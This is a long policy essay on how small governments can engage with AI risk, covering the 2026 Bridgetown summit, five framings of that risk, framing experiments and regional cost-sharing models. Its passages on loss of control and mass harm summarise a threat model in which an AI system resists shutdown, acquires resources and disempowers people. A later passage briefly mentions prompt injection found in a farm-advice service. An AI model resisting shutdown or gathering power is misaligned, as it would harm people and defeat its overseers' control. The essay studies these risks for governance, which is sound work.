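Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reports that 86 countries, including the United States, signed a declaration at the AI summit in Delhi in February, before the break-ins. The declaration relied on voluntary measures and called a better understanding of security important. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, dismissed it as generic promises that suited the industry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, thought it mattered that there were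 any commitments at all. The September text is much more specific about testing and verification, but far fewer governments have signed it. The break-ins may have made some leaders willing to ask for more, but the two countries where companies build most frontier AI have not signed.

Some critics thought that even the September call was too timid. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued that the real problem is governments losing control of companies, not of technology. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* (cash.ch, 2026) reported his view that a global agreement would take years, during which the companies could carry on undisturbed. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce their existing laws against hacking, and threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. This might well work faster,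 but only a few governments could make such threats credible, and a small state would have to wait for the EU and the United States to act.

The Group of 20 large economies pushed in the opposite direction. Their representatives met in North Carolina in September and unanimously backed American guidelines against creating new regulatory bodies for AI (*US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, Business Standard, 2026). Huang, who attended, advised governments to regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm. The leaders of four G20 members, Germany, Canada, Australia and Türkiye, also signed the call by Norway and Finland. A government could hold both positions by supporting an international institution without creating a national one, but an official in a small ministry who wanted to follow the larger countries' lead would find it hard to tell which approach they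 favoured.

### Why Barbados could host a summit

Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and builds no frontier AI, but its prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety with Guterres on 23 November 2026.

The most likely reason is Mottley's reputation for her work on other subjects. She is well known for her work on climate change and for the Bridgetown Initiative, a set of proposals to make international finance cheaper and easier for developing countries to get. On the eve of the summit, Guterres praised Barbados for "punching above its weight" on one issue after another, as allAfrica reported in *Guterres Laments COP31 Outcome, Urges Climate Justice From Barbados* (2026). Gill told Goldberg that Barbados had consistently argued that the countries most exposed to global problems should help shape the response. He also thought a summit there would widen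 a debate that usually centres on the countries where companies develop the most advanced systems.

The format also demanded little of the host. The UN co-hosted, and the organisers did not plan to negotiate a text, which would have required diplomats able to argue over each clause. Global Issues expected about 150 participants, some online, while the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung (2026), citing the UN's advance information, put the number at more than 250. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, held its second meeting alongside the summit.

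Barbados shows that a small state can help bring AI risk to international attention without many specialists. It is less clear how many other small states could do the same. Mottley had spent years building her standing on climate and finance, and a leader without that record might not have persuaded the Secretary-General to come.

### What the hosts asked for

Guterres asked governments for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that could not implement these alone, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). He also wanted countries to tell one another about serious incidents and near misses. Gill described the framework to Goldberg as a way for all countries, whether they host frontier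 developers or only use the products, to reach a shared understanding of which risks to put first and what to do about them. He had said in advance that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

Reports differ on how much Guterres asked for. allAfrica reported that he called on governments to "begin discussions" on a framework. In Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he urged them to develop one within a year, and Mediafax, citing the news agency AFP, quoted him making the same request. Governments could satisfy the first request with a single meeting, but the second sets a deadline of November 2027, and others could see if they missed it.

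The summit also produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua summarised it as an appeal to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. Other proposals included stronger institutions for responding to AI risks and shared regional computing power. Mottley also proposed giving buyers the right to shut off a model in an emergency.

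Much of this would help countries use AI as well as protect themselves from it. That was deliberate, because Gill wanted the summit to take a broad view of risk, on the grounds that AI can do harm wherever people use it without adequate safeguards or local knowledge. One of the two roundtables dealt with managing risk and the other with access, languages and culture. This probably made the summit more attractive to governments that worry about being left behind, and it also meant that ministers could take part without discussing catastrophic risks.

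For example, the United Arab Emirates had signed the call by Norway and Finland and sent a minister of state, Noura Al Kaabi, to the summit in Bridgetown, but the state news agency's report did not mention loss of control. WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) covered her remarks on languages, heritage, AI lessons in schools and her country's own AI models, though she may also have discussed loss of control there. Finland's transport and communications ministry, by contrast, said that the summit had heeded the call. But it gave the main message as human-centred, well-governed AI whose benefits countries share more evenly, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed development* (2026).

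### What nobody agreed to

Governments left Bridgetown with no new obligations. Berliner Zeitung described the hosts' closing statement as a political appeal with no firm financial pledges. Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity and hopes for about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the closing statement names no donors. In July, he put private investment in AI infrastructure over the previous year at almost half a trillion dollars, more than 150 times the initial pledges he hopes for.

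It was also unclear who had endorsed the Bridgetown call. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, although the organisers had expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend. It cited an article in which Gill and Renata Dwan noted that neither country had supported earlier central initiatives on AI safety. The head of the American delegation in Delhi had said in February that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Military uses of AI were not on the programme, though Guterres repeated his demand for a ban on autonomous weapons.

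A separate French initiative had more signatories. In a video message to the summit, President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a country's market. The EU's market is perhaps large enough for it to insist on this, but Barbados would have more trouble because few companies would change a product to keep customers in so small a market.

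What happens next depends on three meetings in 2027: the UN's second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May, an AI summit in Switzerland in June, and Britain's G20 in Manchester in December. Only the first two fall within the year Guterres set. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, about five weeks after setting the deadline. According to Mediafax, he said he would ask his successor to pay particular attention to controlling AI. His departure puts the proposal at the same risk as an initiative in a small ministry, where the person who cares most about it may leave before anyone else has taken charge.

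One part of the plan is already partly organised: a UN-supported network of centres that share training and knowledge about AI. In July more than 20 member states had nominated centres, and by the summit the network had 27 in five regions, as WAM reported in *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). A ministry that wants help can now contact the network, though the number of centres does not show how many can test an AI system.

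### Speeches at the UN

In 2026, 135 leaders raised AI at the General Assembly, which at first sight suggests that AI risk has already reached most governments. Gill told Goldberg that the count had been close to 50 in 2025. That one-year increase is more informative than the rise from three in 2017, when few people outside the field were discussing AI.

The figures do not measure how much leaders said about risk. In a July speech, transcribed by the United Nations as *Setting the Scene* (2026), Guterres recalled that only two leaders besides himself had said the words "artificial intelligence" in 2017. The count of three therefore seems to include any mention of the subject. If the UN counted in the same way in 2026, the 135 would include a leader who spoke mostly about crop forecasts and mentioned danger only briefly.

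A speech to the General Assembly is also usually the work of the foreign ministry and the leader's office, which have good reasons to include whatever other leaders are discussing that year. The officers who would have to deal with AI risk work elsewhere in government and may learn about the speech from the news. Their work will not change unless someone sends them the text with instructions.

Speeches still have some value. An official can quote the prime minister's words when requesting staff to work on AI risk, and an opposition member can ask what the government has done since. This only works if someone at home is paying attention, and the governments with the fewest specialists are the least likely to have such a person.

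### Seats at the table

Attendance figures have similar limits. Nearly 4,000 people registered for or joined the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and Guterres said that for the first time every country had a seat. He later said in Bridgetown that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before.

The figure of 111 cannot be literally right. According to the Jamaica Information Service's *Caribbean Countries Encouraged to Pursue Coordinated Approach to Governance of AI* (2026), Jamaican minister Andrew Wheatley pointed out in September that every state in his region had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. Guterres may have meant something closer to the UN's earlier count of 118 countries that had joined none of seven major AI initiatives. Even on that reading, the Geneva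 meeting brought in many governments that the smaller groups had left out.

El Salvador's ambassador, who co-chaired the Dialogue with Estonia's, told the opening session that effective participation takes much more than being in the room. She listed skills, infrastructure, money and institutions among the things countries need. A delegate without a technical adviser can read out a prepared statement but will struggle to judge a proposal on testing that another country circulates during the meeting.

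International meetings also take up scarce staff time. If the four-officer ministry sends someone to New York in May and to Switzerland in June, it loses a quarter of its digital-policy staff during each trip and while that person prepares. Wheatley argued that a joint position from the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) would carry more weight than fifteen separate ones. It could also save some staff time, because one well-prepared delegate could present it, though the fifteen governments would first have to find time to agree on it.

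### Whether the attention reaches home

A speech or a place at a summit is not enough to put AI risk on a government's domestic agenda, because an official also needs the responsibility and time to work on it.

Caribbean meetings in the months before Bridgetown suggest that AI was on the regional agenda, but mostly for reasons other than severe risks. In July the Caribbean Telecommunications Union and the University of the West Indies held a two-day forum in Trinidad, where a regional task force launched its report on AI. Jamaica Gleaner's *Caribbean charts united course for artificial intelligence* (2026) reported calls for standards that fit the region's scale, training that keeps skilled people at home and ways to pay for pilot projects. In September Wheatley emphasised data protection, infrastructure and speech systems that understand Caribbean English and Creole. Neither news story mentions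 a catastrophe. The task force may have discussed severe risks that the stories left out, but speakers did not make them their main topic.

The subject came to Bridgetown by a different route, through Mottley's office, the UN and the call by Norway and Finland. CARICOM officials may now add incident reporting or model testing to their shared AI policy, in which case the summit will have changed the region's agenda. They could equally treat the Bridgetown call as one more declaration and return to the data protection and language questions that Wheatley raised.

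Barbados also has many other problems to deal with. During his visit, Guterres spoke of repeated shocks that had raised fuel prices and the cost of living there, as CBC Barbados reported in *Guterres commends Barbados for punching above its weight globally* (2026). Higher prices affect voters every week, so a prime minister who champions AI safety abroad can still have good reason to give her government's next vacant post to the energy ministry.

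Signing an international call is no better evidence of domestic work on AI safety than giving a speech, and governments that don't sign may still be doing serious work. Morocco and Nigeria have two of the African strategies that Iluobe and Selvan rated highest on safety, yet neither was among the early supporters that Asianet Newsable named for the Norwegian and Finnish call. The evidence is stronger for Kenya, which signed the call and also belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, so some Kenyan officials should have a continuing reason to work on the subject.

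The test for Barbados will be what its government does after the visitors leave. By the New York meeting in May 2027, a reporter or an opposition politician could ask which official is responsible for following up on the Bridgetown call, how many days a month that person spends on it, and when they last briefed the cabinet.

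## How the risk is framed, and what framing changes

A frame is a way of describing a problem that emphasizes a particular cause, particular victims and a particular kind of remedy. It also affects which officials take the problem on. If an adviser describes AI risk as a threat to export jobs, the trade ministry will probably deal with it, and if the adviser talks about sabotage, the security services probably will. In a government with few technical staff, the ministry that first takes on the issue may be the only one that ever works on it.

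### Five frames

Advocates, officials and international bodies mainly use five frames when they raise AI risk with these governments: development, sovereignty, security, fairness and survival.

In the development frame, the risk is that AI could undo a country's economic progress. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) argues that companies in rich countries may automate the telemarketing and IT work they now send abroad, and that better robots could later replace low-skill manual workers too. Poorer countries would then lose the advantage of cheap labour. Finance, planning and trade ministries are the natural audience, and they are likely to respond with training schemes, new industries and faster adoption of AI. Enthusiasts for AI also use this frame, including the World Bank's chief economist, who sees too little AI as the threat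 to development.

In the sovereignty frame, the problem is dependence on foreign companies and states. Kenyan officials used this frame when they listed "platform power" and "data colonialism" in their AI strategy. Abungu and colleagues add a cultural version. Developers train models on data that over-represents the West, then adjust them using human judgements or written principles, which have their own biases. As a result, offices everywhere may end up relying on systems with Western norms built in. Communications ministries and presidents' offices tend to be receptive to this frame, and the usual remedies are national data centres, models in local languages and tougher contracts with suppliers.

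The security frame is about criminals, armed groups or hostile states using AI. It suits defence and interior ministries, central banks and incident response teams, whose remedies are detection, defence and incident reporting. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), lists four dangers that worry governments with very different politics: attacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. The security frame therefore covers much of catastrophic AI risk, but it can also do harm, because a government that wins funding to counter AI threats might spend it on more surveillance. Abungu and colleagues cite reports of AI surveillance of journalists, politicians and activists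 in Uganda and Zimbabwe.

The fairness frame starts from the fact that a few countries build frontier AI while the rest share the danger. Guterres and Mottley used it in Bridgetown. Foreign ministries usually take it up, because other countries would have to supply the remedies, such as money, training and a say in the rules. It can conflict with the security frame. According to the GCSP commentary, India and many countries in the Global South focus on who has access to frontier models and on what terms. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington and Beijing would agree a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. A foreign ministry could see that protocol as protection, or as a first step towards denying its own country access.

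In the survival frame, advanced AI could kill people everywhere or permanently take control away from them. Guterres used this frame when he called runaway AI an existential threat. Its audience is heads of government, and it implies international testing, verification and limits, since no small state can contain a system built elsewhere. It describes catastrophic risk most directly, but many people dispute its reasoning. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) critically examines each step of the usual argument, which is that AI will rapidly improve itself, become superintelligent, and kill people because its goals conflict with ours. El Louadi works at the University of Tunis, so a minister in the region could easily find an expert who doubts the argument.

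### One attack in four frames

Suppose criminals use AI agents to find a flaw in the software that settles payments between a small country's banks. For nine days shops cannot take cards, mobile money stops working and the government cannot pay salaries. The software belongs to a foreign supplier and runs on a foreign cloud. An adviser who wanted the government to prepare for such an attack could describe it in at least four ways.

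| Frame | Who would handle it | What the adviser might say | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Finance ministry | Nine days without payments would bankrupt small firms and frighten lenders. | Set aside part of the next digital-finance loan for backups and emergency cash. |
| Sovereignty | Communications ministry | The country cannot pay its own workers without a foreign company's help. | Move the system to a data centre at home. |
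| Security | Central bank and incident response team | Attackers can now find flaws faster than our staff can fix them. | Hire two people to be on call, require banks to report attacks within a day and rehearse a shutdown every year. |
| Fairness | Foreign ministry | Other countries earn money from these AI tools and we pay for the damage. | Ask developers to warn affected countries and let their defenders use new models before release. |

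Some of these requests would be more useful than others. Moving a system to a local data centre would not remove a flaw in its software, and staff there might take longer to install the fix. Emergency cash and tested backups would help whether the cause was an AI agent, an ordinary criminal or a hurricane. Early warnings from developers could protect many countries at once, but only if each has somebody who can read them and act. The fairness request therefore depends on the staff asked for in the security request.

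The table leaves out the survival frame because nine days without payments would not threaten humanity, and an adviser who claimed otherwise would lose the minister's trust. But attackers could use the same tools against electricity, hospitals and ports at once, which might be catastrophic. The adviser can prepare for this without mentioning extinction by asking for the yearly rehearsal to include power and telephone failures as well. This would make the rehearsal a little harder to organise but much more useful in the worst case.

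### The case made to Global South governments

The paper by Abungu and colleagues is one of the fullest attempts to persuade these governments that advanced AI is their problem. Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program in Nairobi, and his co-author Duncan Cass-Beggs directs the Global AI Risks Initiative at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. They define "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable tasks at least as well as people, and in 2024 they expected such systems within five to ten years.

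They describe six harms and connect most of them to weaknesses that many of these countries already have. Besides the economic and cultural harms, they discuss armed conflict, authoritarian rule, manipulation and mass death. Foreign powers already supply drones to warring groups, as several states reportedly have in Sudan, and might one day supply much more capable AI weapons. An autocrat could use AI in place of soldiers who might refuse an order, and courts and privacy laws in these countries are often too weak to stop him. Manipulation could be easier where people trust technology more and have had less schooling.

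Unlike the other arguments, the one about mass death does not depend on any weakness of the Global South. Developers cannot yet reliably make an AI system pursue the goals they intend, and a sufficiently capable system might resist shutdown, acquire resources and eventually disempower people. Abungu and colleagues add that such deaths would be particularly unjust in countries that had gained little from the technology, and that extinction would violate the duty to future generations found in many communities' traditions. These are reasons to care, but they do not show that a small government could reduce the danger. A minister could accept the arguments about jobs and surveillance, ignore the one about mass death and still find the paper persuasive.

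Abungu and colleagues doubt that domestic rules would achieve much. People can use virtual private networks to get round a national block on a foreign AI service, and the data centres that run the service may be outside the government's jurisdiction. They also knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. Courts have occasionally done more. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that court-ordered examinations in 2022 found that Buenos Aires' system for recognising fugitives had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list. But local authorities used that system, and a court would find it much harder to examine an AI model hosted abroad.

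They therefore want governments to act while companies are still developing these systems. They recommend expert study groups that focus on highly capable AI, national and regional policies that cover its risks, and coalitions that press AI companies and Western governments. They accept that poverty and conflict already take up much of these governments' attention, but do not say which existing work should get less of it.

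### National interest or global governance

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht makes a strong case against the recommendation to form coalitions. He writes about "middle powers", mostly in Europe, and thinks safety advocates should stop trying to use them to influence AI development in the United States and China. The European Union has repeatedly delayed enforcement of its AI Act, and he expects American companies to enlist their government against any rule that becomes a real burden. He is equally doubtful about a call at the UN for "red lines" on AI, because the UN cannot force a major power to accept limits.

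Leicht also thinks these campaigns do damage. He expects a government under economic and military pressure to distrust advisers who want it to use its limited influence for a global cause, and he thinks Americans may come to see AI safety as a foreign attempt to govern them. He would rather have advocates help each country defend itself against misuse, protect its economy and avoid conflicts that AI could make worse. He argues that they cannot add this to their existing work because they have too few skilled people and their global campaigns weaken their credibility at home. He would accept the change even if it reduced these governments' immediate interest in safety regulation.

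His doubts about leverage apply even more strongly to small states such as Laos. Recent American policy fits his view that great powers act for their own reasons. An executive order of June 2026, described in the GCSP commentary, directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would give the US government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release. The scheme centres on cybersecurity, which the US government wants for its own reasons.

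Leicht's alternative is harder to apply in these states. He expects worried governments to pay for new defences, and points to Europe's rearmament as an opportunity. A government that cannot fill its existing posts may agree that it needs better defences and still have no money for them. International cooperation can serve such a state's national interest, since foreign testing and incident reports would give it information it could not afford to produce. Barbados probably also gained standing by hosting a summit, whatever the summit achieved.

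Loss of control remains a problem for Leicht's approach. If all governments outside the United States and China concentrated on national defences, they would put no pressure on the companies where such a failure would begin. Leicht replies that the pressure would not work anyway. A ministry with four digital-policy officers may reasonably compromise by signing a well-drafted international call, which takes little time, and spending most of its working hours on defences at home.

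### Pairing safety with existing goals

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone proposes a way to make progress without first persuading a government to care about AI safety. She advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and wrote the piece after governments' interest in AI safety had dropped sharply. Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in 2023. For the 2025 follow-up in Paris, the organisers renamed it an "AI Action Summit", and the American vice president, JD Vance, told the audience he was not there to talk about safety.

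She suggests measures that reduce AI risk and also serve a goal the government already has. Her examples are defences against AI-related threats, such as faster vaccine development; a public body able to track AI capabilities; and preparation for crises such as AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure. Governments with limited administrative capacity will find crisis preparation the most realistic. Few of them could develop vaccines, and they lack the specialists to monitor frontier models, but most already have some plan for storms, floods or power cuts that they could extend.

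Whittlestone requires the other benefit to be real, and she rejects slipping safety measures into policy under false pretences. A false pretext would be dishonest, and also risky for an adviser in a small government. If the central bank discovers that a "fraud prevention" project does nothing about fraud, it will probably ignore that adviser's next warning, and there may be nobody else to give one.

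An adviser can check a proposal by asking whether the ministry would still want it if catastrophic AI risk turned out to be negligible, and whether it would still help if that risk turned out to be serious. Keeping tested offline copies of hospital records passes both tests. A register of large AI data centres fails the first in a country that has none and expects none. Lessons in spotting fake videos may be worthwhile, but they fail the second because they would do almost nothing about an attack on the power grid or a system outside human control.

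### When attention leads to the wrong measure

The main failure of near-term frames is that they can win a government's attention without reducing catastrophic risk. Suppose an adviser who worries about loss of control decides the minister will listen only to a warning about elections. The adviser plays a faked recording of a candidate, and the minister orders a law against deceptive AI content. Two of the ministry's four officers spend eight months drafting it. The law may protect voters, but it does nothing about attacks on essential services or about systems that escape their developers' control. It may make those problems harder to raise, because the minister can now say the government has dealt with AI risk.

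Something similar has happened in the United States, whose government has far more staff. Schiff (2022), in *Setting the Agenda for AI*, studied federal documents, the media and public discussion there, and found that AI's social and ethical effects received a lot of attention. But policymakers' treatment of these effects remained partly superficial, and discussion of them tended to become part of a debate about economic innovation and competition with other powers. An issue can enter the debate by being attached to a more popular one and still have little influence on what the government does.

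Near-term measures can still be a useful start when they leave behind staff and skills. Whittlestone argues that preparing for attacks expected within a year would also help governments notice early signs of more extreme threats. Two new members of an incident response team could later learn to deal with AI agents, whereas a law on fake recordings would be hard to adapt to that purpose. Advocates who use a near-term frame should therefore include the severe case in the request, as in the payment rehearsal that assumes a power failure, because the minister may have moved on before a later conversation.

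### What experiments have found

The best experiment on how policymakers respond to framing comes from the United States. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office received one of six versions at random. The email contained a story, expert information or just the organisation's background, and emphasised either technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

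Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. The researchers concluded that stories worked as well as expert information and found no difference between the ethical and economic frames. This is somewhat encouraging for an adviser who has a good local example but few statistics. But the percentages are relative increases, a click is a much smaller step than giving an official responsibility for the issue, and none of the six emails described a catastrophe.

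*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more overall, and that states that had not yet passed AI laws also engaged more. Governments with limited administrative capacity often have few staff and no AI law, so the first finding suggests they would engage less and the second suggests they would engage more. If staffing matters more, even well-framed information will often go unread in the governments that most need it.

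In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about human extinction make people worry less about present problems. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most American and the rest British. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, some about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and others about benefits. A control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in a single newspaper style, so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

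On a five-point scale, the extinction stories raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the smaller rise was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

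In the second experiment, however, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The larger third experiment found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction. A small effect on some measures is still possible, but a large one is unlikely among people like their participants.

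*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and reports that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. The researchers think extinction is harder to campaign on because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot see how the danger relates to their own lives. Some of the researchers work for advocacy organisations, so an independent replication would be valuable. Advocates could also take the results as a reason to drop catastrophe from their message altogether, with the consequences described above.

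No comparable experiment appears to have been run in a lower-income country, so it is unclear whether the American and British results hold there. Surveys cited by Abungu and colleagues found that people in Brazil, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did. Warnings might therefore meet more resistance, or they might surprise people more and have a larger effect. Testing this on ministries would be difficult because each country has so few of them. Researchers could instead send different versions of a briefing to members of parliament in several countries, then check six months later which offices had given someone responsibility for the subject.

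### Present harms and frontier risk

Many critics think catastrophic risk already gets too much attention. A *Nature* editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics concerned with the Global South add that wealthy countries have chosen which dangers count. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects to treating existential risk as the most important risk, without dismissing it, and asks whose livelihood is at stake. It cites the misinformation campaigns in Kenya, which predate today's language models, as an example of what AI could soon make much worse.

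The strongest evidence for this view concerns systems that governments already use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe their organisation's audit of a Latin American government's tool for identifying children at risk, which drew on data about 3.9 million children. The tool missed roughly one in four of the children whom the authorities separated from their families. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, though its developers had left them out of the training data. The institutions that commissioned the audit received it in March 2020 and never released it. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments across the Global South in ten years. AI safety institutes, which study frontier models, would not have examined the child-welfare tool.

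Supporters of frontier-risk work can reply that they did not create this gap. The audit was finished and shelved before any government had an AI safety institute, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard themselves blame a lack of funders who require independent checks. New institutions could still prolong the problem if donors and ministers came to believe that these institutions covered all of AI safety.

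Some supporters go further and treat Hoes and Gilardi's experiments as conclusive. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Surveys of individuals can't establish that. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. An officer who worries about both biased welfare scores and human extinction may have time to work on only one of them.

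Some work serves both purposes. When Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation assessed an AI service that advises farmers in Kenya and India, it found no structured defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text to make an AI system misbehave. The team running the service also had no plan for AI-specific incidents. Fixing these weaknesses would protect farmers now and give local staff practice that would help in a more serious attack. The overlap is limited, though, because correcting a biased score would not keep the payment system running, and testing a frontier model would not find a child the welfare tool had missed.

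If a foreign donor funds a post on severe AI risks and would not have funded an auditor, a small ministry gives up little except the time its officers spend supervising the new hire. The critics' objection is much stronger if the ministry pays for the post from its own budget, and the minister should then compare the post directly with an auditor for the systems already in use.

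## Arguments from harm that crosses borders within a region

A ministry that cannot pay for a full post on severe AI risks may be able to pay a fifth of the cost. An adviser can argue that neighbouring states should split the cost of preparing for these risks because they share some of the danger.

A regional externality is a harm or benefit that one state's action or neglect creates for its neighbours. For example, if a government never updates the computers at its border posts, criminals can use them to break into a neighbour's customs system. If the government hires an engineer who spots the attack early and warns the neighbour, the neighbour benefits without paying any of the engineer's salary. A finance minister who counts only domestic effects will usually spend too little on protection.

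### How harm from AI could spread

The best-documented way for harm to cross a border is an attack through a neighbour's weak systems. Criminals have long used poorly defended computers in one country to reach targets in another, and some have used commercial AI models against government agencies. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, lists crime and failures of critical systems among the AI risks that already do considerable harm. An AI-assisted attack that spreads through linked networks and disables several governments at once is still conjecture.

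Neighbouring countries may also share banks, undersea cables or a power grid. These can fail for reasons unrelated to AI, as in March 2024, when damage to cables off West Africa disrupted the internet in several countries. AI agents might cause such a failure, or an operator might give a faulty AI system control of the grid, but neither has yet happened on a regional scale.

The argument about AI-assisted outbreaks is partly conjecture. Diseases cross borders, and false information, which AI makes easier to produce, can make them harder to stop. Segun and colleagues cite Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where false information led people to refuse treatment or even attack health workers. The greater fear is that AI will help somebody make a dangerous pathogen, but nobody has traced an outbreak to AI.

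The most speculative route is a lightly regulated computing site where a company runs a system that stricter countries would not allow. The host country would collect the rent and taxes, but its neighbours would share the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for a similar problem, in which two developers compete and each would lose D in a catastrophe. A developer that considers only its own loss will launch a system once the system's value exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the investment and π is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Counting both developers' losses would replace D with 2D and so raise the value required for launch.

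The same reasoning applies to a host state with four neighbours. Suppose a site costs 10 and has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that would cost each of the five states 500. The host would approve any site worth more than about 15 to it, but for the region as a whole, the site should be worth at least 35.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

What a region should pay for depends on how national efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three possibilities in 1983. If n states make efforts x₁, x₂, … xₙ, regional protection P could be:

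- the sum, P = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, when every contribution adds to the total;
- the minimum or "weakest link", P = min(x₁, x₂, … xₙ), when the region is only as safe as its least protected member;
- the maximum or "best shot", P = max(x₁, x₂, … xₙ), when one state's success is enough for everybody.

Suppose five states make efforts of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Regional protection is 15 if it equals the sum of their efforts, 1 if it equals the minimum and 5 if it equals the maximum. A donor who can pay for one more unit of effort may give it to any state under the sum. Under the minimum, the donor should help the weakest state, which raises protection from 1 to 2. Under the maximum, the donor should help the strongest state, which raises protection from 5 to 6.

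| Route | Documented | Conjecture | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour's weak systems | Attacks across borders; attacks that use AI | One AI-assisted attack that disables several governments | Minimum |
| Shared banks, cables and grids | Failures that affect several countries, without AI | The same failures caused by AI | Minimum for security, sum for spare capacity |
| AI-assisted outbreak | Epidemics that cross borders; harmful false information | A pathogen made with AI's help | Minimum for detection, maximum for a vaccine |
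| Lightly regulated computing sites | Differences between national rules | A company that moves dangerous work to the laxest state | Minimum |

The minimum appears in every row because attackers and companies can often choose where to go, and a disease spreads furthest from the place that is slowest to notice it. This gives richer states a selfish reason to help weaker neighbours. Once a state is better protected than its neighbours, it may gain more by paying for an engineer in the weakest country nearby than by spending more at home.

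The weakest-link argument is overstated. A ministry with very poor security is mainly a danger to itself if its computers don't connect to anyone else's, and attackers do not always find the weakest point. An adviser who uses this argument should be able to name a specific connection, such as a shared payment system or customs database.

### A joint warning desk

Suppose five states consider a joint desk to collect reports of AI-assisted attacks and send out warnings and fixes. It would cost 10 units a year and give each state a benefit of 3. No state would build it alone, because 3 is less than 10. If all five split the cost equally, each would pay 2 and have a net gain of 1.

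If one state refuses to pay, the other four pay 2.5 each and gain only 0.5. The state that refused still gets a benefit of 3 if it receives the warnings anyway, which is more than it would have gained by joining, so every state is tempted to refuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives such free-riding as one reason countries invest too little in shared safety.

If two states refuse, the remaining three would each have to pay about 3.3 for a benefit of 3, and the desk closes. So if only one state refuses, the other four have a reason to stay, since each knows that leaving would end the warnings. But if several governments wait to see who else will pay, the desk may never open.

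The members could send warnings only to states that pay. A state outside would then get nothing, and would gain 1 by joining. But excluding it could hurt the members if its networks are the least secure in the region. Suppose attackers keep getting in through those networks, so that the desk's benefit to each member falls from 3 to 2.4. The four members, who each pay 2.5, would then each lose 0.1. They would do better to let the fifth state in for free, provided it installs the fixes.

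Equal shares may also be unfair. If the five benefits were 6, 3, 3, 2 and 1, the total would still be 15, but the state with the smallest benefit would lose by paying 2. If each state paid two-thirds of its benefit, the contributions would still cover the cost and everyone would gain. But each government would then have a reason to understate how much it needs the desk.

These sums also leave out the time needed to negotiate an agreement. A ministry with four digital-policy officers may accept that the desk is worth having but have nobody free to negotiate the terms.

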